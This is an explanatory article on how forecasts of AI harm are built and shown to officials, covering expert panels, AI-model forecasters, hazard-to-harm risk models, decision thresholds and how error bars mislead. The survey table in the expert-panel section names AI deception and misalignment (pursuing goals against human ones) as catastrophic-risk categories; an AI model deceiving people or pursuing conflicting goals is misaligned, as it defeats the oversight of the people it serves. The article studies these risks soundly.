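# Presenting uncertain forecasts of AI harm to decision-makers: scenario tools and interval displays

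## What a decision-maker needs from a forecast of AI harm

Governments and companies receive forecasts of how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) might do and how much a given safety measure would reduce it. These forecasts may take the form of a probability with a range around it, a set of written scenarios, or a dashboard that lets users change an assumption and see how the result changes. Researchers study how these formats affect people's decisions, but most of their work comes from weather, climate, economic, intelligence and development policy, and little comes from AI. Here, "decision-maker" means an official or executive who has to act on a forecast but has no training in statistics or AI.

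### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast of harm has six parts: an outcome threshold (the level of harm that counts as the event), a time horizon, a condition, a probability, a range and a source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey on biological weapons, includes all six. In the survey, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system could match the best team of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

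The probability in a forecast of AI harm depends heavily on how severe the harm must be to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers its standing panel gave to several questions about harm in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. If one adviser tells a minister "62%" and another says "1%", both may be quoting the same panel. Other surveys use different thresholds. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and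 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030.

The time horizon can mislead just as badly, because the same risk looks smaller as a yearly figure than as a total through 2050. A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 7% over 25 years, and 1.5% a year adds up to about 31%.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else is true. It is of direct use to someone choosing a policy when the condition is something they can choose, such as a law, rather than a state of the world that most officials cannot, such as slow or rapid AI progress. The biosecurity survey asked about both kinds of condition. Supposing that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that companies kept their models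 proprietary and guarded them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and that the law made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes decision-makers' historical neglect of forecasts partly to the forecasts' failure to show how decisions affect outcomes, and recommends conditional questions as the remedy.

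A forecast's condition may also have been met already. Most of the biosecurity experts expected AI to reach the virology result only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. An official who remembered only the 0.3% would be relying on a figure from people who mostly thought this capability was years away.

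The survey's chart shows a 95% confidence interval of the median, which estimates where the median would lie if the institute drew its panel again. This interval is usually narrower than the spread of individual forecasts, and a reader can easily confuse the two. A decision-maker also needs to know who made a forecast, because groups can differ. On the 50-death question, the general public gave 35%, the median expert 62%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) 70%.

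### What a range can mean

The FBI put losses from cybercrime at nearly $21 billion for 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. This forecast gives a range for a measurable quantity, so anyone can see where in the range the losses fell once the FBI publishes its figure for 2031.

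A range around the probability of a single event can never be checked against the outcome. Suppose forecasters put the risk of a disaster next year at anything from 0.2% to 10%. At the end of the year, the disaster will either have happened or not, and neither result will reveal what the probability was. The range describes how far the forecasters disagree or how unsure each of them is, not disasters of different sizes, though an official used to budget projections might read it that way. On expert panels, the range often reflects both disagreement and individual uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own answers each made up roughly half of the total variation.

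Uncertainty can come from chance or from lack of knowledge. Studying a fair coin before a toss cannot settle how it will land. Once the coin has landed and is covered, the result is a fact you don't know, although the sensible probability of heads is still a half. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), the source of the covered-coin example, calls uncertainty from chance "aleatory" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". Even the probability of a half depends on what you know about the coin and how it is tossed or spun. A tossed coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, a US penny spun on its edge lands heads only about 20% of the time, and a coin supplied by a trickster may have two heads.

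Most of the uncertainty in forecasts of harm from advanced AI comes from lack of knowledge. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes this to the absence of historical data, large gaps in risk analysis and unequal access to information, and predicts that it will persist under the current way of developing AI. Two forecasters can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of fifty without either making an arithmetic error, and a good experiment could change both estimates. Evidence can narrow the part of the range that comes from lack of knowledge, but not the part that comes from chance.

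Forecasts also carry what van der Bles and colleagues call indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence rather than about the event. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% confidence is a property of the forecasting process, and it would apply equally to a forecast that was itself a probability. If a display shows a single unlabelled percentage, the reader has to guess whether it is the probability of the event or the confidence in the forecasting process.

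### The decisions at stake

A regulator deciding on a rule needs to know what difference the rule would make. US federal agencies have been legally required to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Restrictions on AI models are a current issue. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the terms of the question because the models had already been released.

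To decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk, a decision-maker needs an estimate of how well the spending would work as well as a forecast of the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates the amount for a whole economy. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how effective the spending is. The paper's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on future generations.

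Barrett and colleagues describe an executive at an AI developer or a regulator who must use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a model or let it keep running. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The executive may have little time and a limited technical background. The paper cites a skills gap in government: UK regulators at a workshop reported too few technical experts, and less than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the US go into government. This shortage makes it likely that senior officials will misread a technical forecast, but the evidence does not measure how often they do, and it is even less informative about executives inside AI companies.

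Barrett and colleagues assume that an executive makes a decision in four stages. The executive lists the possible actions and their consequences, puts a value on each consequence, estimates its probability given each action, and picks the action with the greatest expected benefit. The display should ideally help with the first three stages. It should also define "unacceptable", and the paper offers a template: a probability above X% of losing more than $Y billion, or more than Z lives in a million. The paper rightly leaves X, Y and Z blank. No forecaster can fill them in, because how much risk to accept is a value judgement for the executive or whoever appointed the executive.

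A safety case is unlikely to give an executive a reassuringly high confidence figure. When Barrett and colleagues applied standard methods to a fragment of a safety case with seven components, 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They thought this would be very hard to reach, and harder still for a full case. They advise showing the confidence figure in a diagram beside the quality of the evidence and argument and the degree of scientific agreement, and testing such visuals in randomised trials.

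### A rule for acting

When the only question is whether to adopt a safety measure, the fourth stage comes down to one line of arithmetic, at least for someone neutral towards risk. To be neutral is to regard a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as losing $1 billion for certain. Without the measure, the expected loss is the probability of the disaster times the loss it would bring. With the measure it is a lower probability times the same loss, plus the cost of the measure. The second sum is smaller than the first whenever

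cost of the measure < (fall in probability) × (loss).

Dividing a measure's cost by the loss it could prevent gives the decision threshold, the smallest fall in probability that makes the measure worthwhile. If a measure costs $1 billion a year and the possible loss is $500 billion, it has to cut the yearly probability of that loss by at least 0.2 percentage points. Cost and probability must cover the same period. Because the threshold applies to the reduction in risk rather than its initial level, there may be a very good reason to adopt a measure that halves a 1% risk, but none to adopt one that leaves a 62% risk unchanged.

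The size of the loss needs as much care as its probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers a case in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and a study of the operational side of an attack also shows significant results. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates with about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damages a year. By the rule, a measure that cancelled the whole rise would be worth up to $120 billion a year. These figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 2 million people, twenty times the 100,000 deaths in the biosecurity survey's threshold. An outcome threshold is the least harm that counts,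 so using it as the expected harm may undervalue a measure many times over. GovAI reports high uncertainty in all its forecasts, so the $120 billion is better read as an illustration of the method than as a reliable valuation.

A rule based only on expected loss leaves out risk aversion and permanence, which a sensible official might care about. Most people will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of a large risk, which is why they buy insurance. A government can ignore the risk in some small gambles, but hardly in one on the scale of its whole economy. The rule also treats a loss that a country recovers from in five years the same as a permanent one if the dollar figures match. Deaths are permanent, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is also permanent in practice, because nobody can recall the copies.

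Waiting to learn more can also have value. Suppose a measure has an unrecoverable upfront cost of $10 billion and is equally likely to save $20 billion or $4 billion. The average saving is $12 billion, so the rule favours adoption, with an expected gain of $2 billion. But if a study due next year will reveal which figure is right, an official who waits can adopt the measure only in the good case, for an expected gain of $5 billion minus any harm that occurs because of the year's delay. If that harm is under $3 billion, waiting is better. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argues that US agencies should make such calculations far more often because they rarely discuss how easily they could revoke a regulation or what they might gain by postponing it.

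It is much less clear whether this favours delay for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": a policymaker who acts too early may entrench an ineffective measure, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The case for waiting is stronger if the rule would be hard to repeal and weaker if the harm would be impossible to undo. It also depends on the policymaker learning something useful in the meantime.

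### Better decisions and distortions

A display improves a decision if it brings the choice closer to what the decision rule recommends on the information the decision-maker had. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) builds a decision problem from an uncertain state of the world, a signal about that state, a set of actions, and a rule that scores each action in each state. Here the state is whether the disaster happens, the signal is the display, the actions are to adopt or refuse the safety measure, and the score is the money lost. The right choice is the one with the best expected score given the signal. An official who pays for a safety measure has therefore not made a mistake merely because no disaster would have happened without it.

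A distortion is a change in decisions caused by the form of a display rather than its information. If officials adopt a measure after seeing a bar chart and comparable officials refuse it after seeing the same figures in a table, at least one of the formats is distorting decisions. A range added to a bare probability, however, is new information, and a reader who changes a decision because of it may be right to do so.

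Experiments often fail to meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the right choice. This matters for AI harm because the simple rule leaves out considerations such as risk aversion. An official who pays $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion may have misread the chart or may dislike risk, and no one can tell which unless the experimenter has told participants how to score the outcomes. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) notes that a yes-or-no choice also reveals little about belief, because many beliefs lead to the same answer. For example, a chart could double an official's estimate of the risk without changing the decision.

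In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, five forecasters estimate the probability that an AI-related disaster costing $220 billion will occur in a given year. They then estimate it again, assuming a safety measure that costs $2 billion a year is in force.

| Forecaster (invented) | Yearly risk without the measure | Yearly risk with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.25% |
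| C | 1% | 0.5% |
| D | 3% | 1.5% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

A risk-neutral official must decide whether to adopt the measure. All five forecasters expect it to halve the risk, but their estimates of that risk differ fiftyfold, so they also disagree fiftyfold on how much the measure would reduce the probability of harm. The official's decision rule can use only one figure for that reduction.

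## Where the probabilities and their ranges come from

Most published probabilities of AI harm come from surveys of experts, AI models prompted for forecasts, or risk models, which multiply estimates along a path from a hazard to a harm. Each method gives a central figure and usually a range. These ranges can all appear as the same error bar on a chart, but depending on the method, the bar might show how much people disagree, how much a panel's average would change with different experts, how much four AI models differ, or how unsure a few specialists are about the inputs to a calculation.

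### Expert panels

The MIT survey of 24 AI risks used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each expert needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions, and rated only the risks they claimed to know about. As a result, up to 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

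For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The points given to the top level are that expert's probability of a catastrophe. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study reports the panel's mean for each scenario.

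| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval of that mean | Mean with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

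With mitigations, the number of risks at 10% or more fell from 18 to five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). This drop looks larger than the underlying changes in probability because several risks are close to 10%. The probability of catastrophe from AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it is no longer counted, though it is only 3 points below environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparison and acknowledge that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it.

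The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping. To bootstrap a mean from 120 answers, a researcher draws 120 answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. This interval, like the biosecurity survey's interval for its median, does not measure how much the experts disagreed, and they disagreed a great deal. In this survey, 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With a mean of 21.5% and no answers below zero, many answers must have been far below the mean and some far above it.

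The two scenarios also don't measure the effect of any particular law. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which mitigations would work. An official can read the table as evidence that experts think moderate effort would help, but can't use it to estimate how much a licensing scheme would help.

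It would also be a mistake to add the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could trigger another. For example, an AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, includes the researchers' warning against combining the probabilities into one figure.

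The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey, according to *Introducing LEAP*, so the institute can follow changes in opinion. In the ninth wave, the institute asked panelists how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

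The median expert gave probabilities of 0.08% in the slow world and 1% in the rapid world for 2030, 1% and 5% for 2050, and 2% and 10% for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase from the slow world to the rapid one, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 medians differ by a factor of 12.5. A ratio of two medians may also differ from a typical expert's own ratio. For AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, the institute avoided this problem by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median, which was 67% in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one.

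The 1% and 5% figures for 2050 are both medians, and the gap between them shows how much experts think the speed of AI progress matters. A bar drawn from one to the other and labelled "expert range" would be misleading, because many individual forecasts could lie outside it. It would also show neither the disagreement between experts nor the individual uncertainty that Murphy and colleagues measured.

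### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly run in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. Because AI models don't tire, the institute can ask them about many more outcomes, dates and levels of harm than it could ask a human panel.

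The dashboard described in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. No more than one model can come from each model family. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, the median was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts, asked a similar question a few months earlier, gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

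The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. Four labelled dots would show this pattern, which a bar from 1.5% to 7.5% would hide, and would take up no more room.

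Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between four people who worked separately. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic the other two, and all four may have been trained on much of the same text. When they search the web, they can also find the same published forecasts, including those of human panels. If they share a mistaken assumption, the range of their estimates will not reveal it.

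A forecast that changes every week also needs a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), published in October, gives the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, whereas the figure at launch was 6%. The difference may come from a later run, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't tell.

The institute also asks the models how the risk depends on AI capability. Each model first forecasts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead. On 10 September the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a higher score that, by its own forecast, has only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Each of the four models used its own high score, so their second forecasts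 did not all assume exactly the same level of capability.

The same exercise would be more useful to a policymaker if the condition were a policy. A researcher can describe a law to a model, ask for the probability of harm with the law in force and again without it, and compare the answers. The researcher can then easily reword the law and repeat the procedure. The institute's white paper on the dashboard includes forecasts of this kind, which the institute calls preliminary.

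Such simulated policy effects may be inaccurate or misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested AI models about a year before the article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose a government would pass a strict AI law only after a near-disaster. A forecaster told that the law has passed might reasonably infer that AI has become more dangerous and give a higher probability of harm, even if the law itself reduces the risk.

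Conditional forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 1% risk if a law passes, a 2% risk if it doesn't, and an even chance of the law passing, its overall forecast should be 1.5%. If it gives 3% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. The check works for a single forecaster but can fail for a panel's medians, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't test a policy, because the scatter in its answers measures the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

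### Models of the path from hazard to harm

A risk model breaks a disaster into stages and estimates each of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure in six steps and developed it on cyberattacks. They start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by asking which attacks have been common, which are plausible, and where AI would help most. Next they break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate:

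expected yearly damage = (number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker per year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per success).

The chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities, because an attacker may have to get into a network, avoid detection and then extract a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimate all the quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical rates and incident reports. They then pick benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators of what an AI system can do. Experts estimate each quantity again, supposing that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one the AI system can reliably solve. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that links benchmark scores to risk.

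Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and can revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each quantity from its range of plausible values, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products is the model's range. Because Murray and colleagues pool draws from several experts, this range includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

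The range around a damage forecast depends heavily on whether the errors in its inputs are independent. In an invented example, 40 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and $20 million of damage per success. That gives two successful attacks a year and expected damage of $40 million. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of the four numbers is within a factor of three of the truth, with errors equally likely in either direction and following a bell curve when measured as multiples. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for expected damage is $4.4 million to $360 million, a factor of nine either way. If the errors all go the same way, the same best guesses and expert confidence give a range of $0.5 million to $3.2 billion, a factor of 81 either way.

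Errors about AI could easily go the same way. Experts who underestimate how capable AI systems will become may set the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success all too low. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying every estimate to a stated level of AI performance, but experts could still share an error about how much that performance helps criminals. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this kind of dependence, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A range from a risk model should therefore come with a statement of whether the simulation treated its inputs as independent.

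Murray and colleagues specify that their experts' intervals express lack of knowledge about each quantity and leave out its natural variation. A range simulated from such intervals is therefore not a forecast of next year's losses, though it is easy to mistake for one. In the invented example, even if every best guess is right, the number of successful attacks will vary by chance around an average of two. If attacks succeed independently, about 14% of years will have none. Losses in those years would be zero, well below the $4.4 million at the bottom of the simulated range, without any error in the model.

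### What one error bar can hide

| Source | Central figure | Range | What the range measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean, 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | Where the mean might fall with another panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, catastrophe by 2050 | Medians, 1% and 5% | 1–5%, if someone joins the two | The gap between slow and rapid AI progress |
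| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models, catastrophe by 2050 | Median, 6% | 1.5–7.5% | Disagreement between four AI models |
| Invented cyber risk model, independent errors | Median, $40 million | $4.4–360 million | Uncertainty about the model's inputs |

The human experts' range for dangerous capabilities describes the stability of an average over about 120 people, whose individual answers were probably scattered over most of the scale. If these ranges appeared on one chart as bars of the same style, a reader would probably compare their lengths. The top of the experts' bar is only about 1.6 times its bottom, while the top of the AI models' bar is five times its bottom, so the reader might naturally conclude, mistakenly, that the experts agreed with one another more closely than the AI models did.

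The five invented forecasters put the yearly risk of a $220 billion disaster at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. If 100 people in a panel of 500 gave each of these answers, the answers would still range from 0.2% to 10%, with the middle half between 0.5% and 3%. The 95% confidence interval of the mean would be about 2.6% to 3.3%. The confidence interval of the median would have no width, because practically every redrawn panel of 500 would again have a median of 1%. These ranges all correctly describe the same 500 answers, but an official who saw only the median's confidence interval, unlabelled, might think the experts were certain.

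More research also affects each kind of range differently. Recruiting more experts narrows a confidence interval but does not change how much experts actually disagree, and it can widen the gap between the lowest and highest answers but never narrow it. Adding a fifth AI model might widen or narrow the apparent disagreement without providing any new information about the danger. Better data on how often cyberattacks succeed would narrow a cyber model's simulated range and might bring human forecasters closer together. An official deciding whether to commission another study needs to know which ranges the study could narrow.

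### One figure from five forecasters

With only the original five forecasters, the median is 1%. The mean is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1 + 3 + 10) ÷ 5 = 2.94%, nearly three times as high, and the full range is 0.2% to 10%. Whether the official should adopt the safety measure depends on which average is used. The measure costs $2 billion a year and the possible loss is $220 billion, so it has to cut the yearly probability by at least 0.91 percentage points to justify its cost. Halving the risk cuts the median by 0.5 points, which is too little, and the mean by 1.47 points, which is enough.

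The mean is the right summary for a risk-neutral official who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Giving each of the five estimates a one-in-five chance of being correct produces an overall probability of 2.94%, which is the mean. Forecaster E's 10% should then have a large influence, because the disaster is most likely if E is right. But equal weighting is a judgement, and the decision can depend on it. If the official learned that E had misread the question and so dropped E's estimate, the mean fall would shrink to 0.59 points and the measure would no longer be worth its cost.

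The median protects against that sort of mistake. If E had said 20% or 90%, the median would still be 1%, so the median is a sensible choice when some answers may be careless or exaggerated to influence policy. It is also the natural way to summarize what a typical forecaster believes. But the median ignores how large the high estimates are, even when the people who gave them know something the others don't. For a rare disaster with a very large loss, those estimates may account for most of the expected harm.

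The full range can't go into the decision rule, but on a small panel it is a fair way to report disagreement, as long as it isn't presented as an interval with a stated probability, such as 95%. It is more useful with the individual forecasts marked on it. The expected falls are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 5 points, so A, B and C would reject the measure on cost, and D and E would adopt it. The official can then see that the decision depends on whether D and E have good reasons, and can ask them.

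The choice between mean and median also affects comparisons of published forecasts. The MIT study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its experts and its AI models. When a few people give very high answers, as seems likely in the MIT study, the mean will be well above the median. This is one reason MIT's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is so far above the 0.3% that the institute's experts gave for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. The difference in outcome thresholds probably matters more, because the MIT study counts damage of at least $100 billion as a catastrophe.

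The simulated range for cyber damage has the same skew. In the invented model with independent errors, the median of expected yearly damage is $40 million, but the mean is about $98 million. When all the errors go in the same direction, the median stays the same and the mean rises to about $1.4 billion. A company that bought insurance based on the median would be badly underinsured.

### Which forecasts can be scored

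Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most to a government. Suppose that ten years pass without the disaster that the five forecasters were asked about. The chance of this is 98% if A's estimate of 0.2% a year is right, 90% if C's 1% is right, and 35% if E's 10% is right. Ten years without the disaster would therefore hardly help to distinguish A's estimate from C's, and would count against E's without ruling it out. The official would have to decide about the safety measure long before then.

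Forecasts of smaller or more frequent events will be easier to check. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a one-in-four chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The AI models' forecast of 176 on the Epoch index can be compared with the actual score in March 2027. Harford sees an advantage in the dashboard's questions about smaller losses of money or life, because people can observe the results and may learn something about the larger risks. How much they learn will depend on whether the smaller and larger harms have the same causes. Success at predicting online fraud, for instance, would be weak evidence that a forecaster understands engineered pandemics.

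Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions can come true. The median expert on the institute's panel expects the FBI to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish its figure years before anyone knows which forecast to compare it with. In the MIT study, at most one of the two scenarios can occur, and someone will have to judge both whether governments' actions by 2030 counted as business as usual and how much of the harm AI caused. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of expert belief, and don't claim that events given a 10% probability will happen 10% of the time.

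Because there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with, researchers have looked at the forecasters' records on other questions. The MIT experts were specialists in AI risk with no established forecasting record, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They also report that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but an official's decision could depend on a factor of two. The AI models' record is better documented. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. This is good evidence of skill on questions that have been scored, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 can't be scored yet. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable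 to inform policy* argues that such figures are not based on any validated method.

Risk models offer more places to look for errors, because an expert can challenge a single input. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test was very small, and it showed that the expert could spot planted errors, which is easier than knowing the true values. Comparing predictions with recorded yearly losses will be a stronger test. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses from some type of cyberattack by ten and recorded losses hardly change, the model will need revising. Biological attacks provide far less data, although the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on how common they can be.

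## Deciding whether to give a number, a range or words

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe for accuracy, so an adviser has to decide whether to show a minister a probability at all. The adviser could give a single percentage, a range, a phrase such as "very unlikely", or no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

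Their objection is narrow. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and they don't mind companies using extinction forecasts privately. In the preface to their 2026 reissue, they call quantitative forecasts good in general. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a forecast of cybercrime losses, and it applies only partly to a forecast of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because epidemics of that size have happened before.

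### The argument against probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, to be legitimate, a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so, and that a bare number isn't a justification. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would harm the people and companies that benefit from those models. They say a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that none of these can justify a probability of extinction.

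The obvious reply is that whatever a government does implies something about the probability. A risk-neutral official who rejects the $2 billion measure from the earlier example because of its cost is acting as if the measure would cut the yearly risk of the $220 billion disaster by less than 0.91 percentage points. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, applies this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's own positions. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk and recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asks how large the increase is and what the range is. Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it gives an official a reason to demand stronger evidence for a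 ban than for a research grant, but the official's decision still implies something about the probability.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. Different choices of class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) set out the opposing view that every event is unique in some way, and describe how better forecasters, training and statistical methods improve forecasts of unique political events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness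 is a matter of degree and that such forecasting works in geopolitics. The dispute is over how far this skill extends, and success in forecasting treaties and wars is weak evidence that people can forecast extinction.

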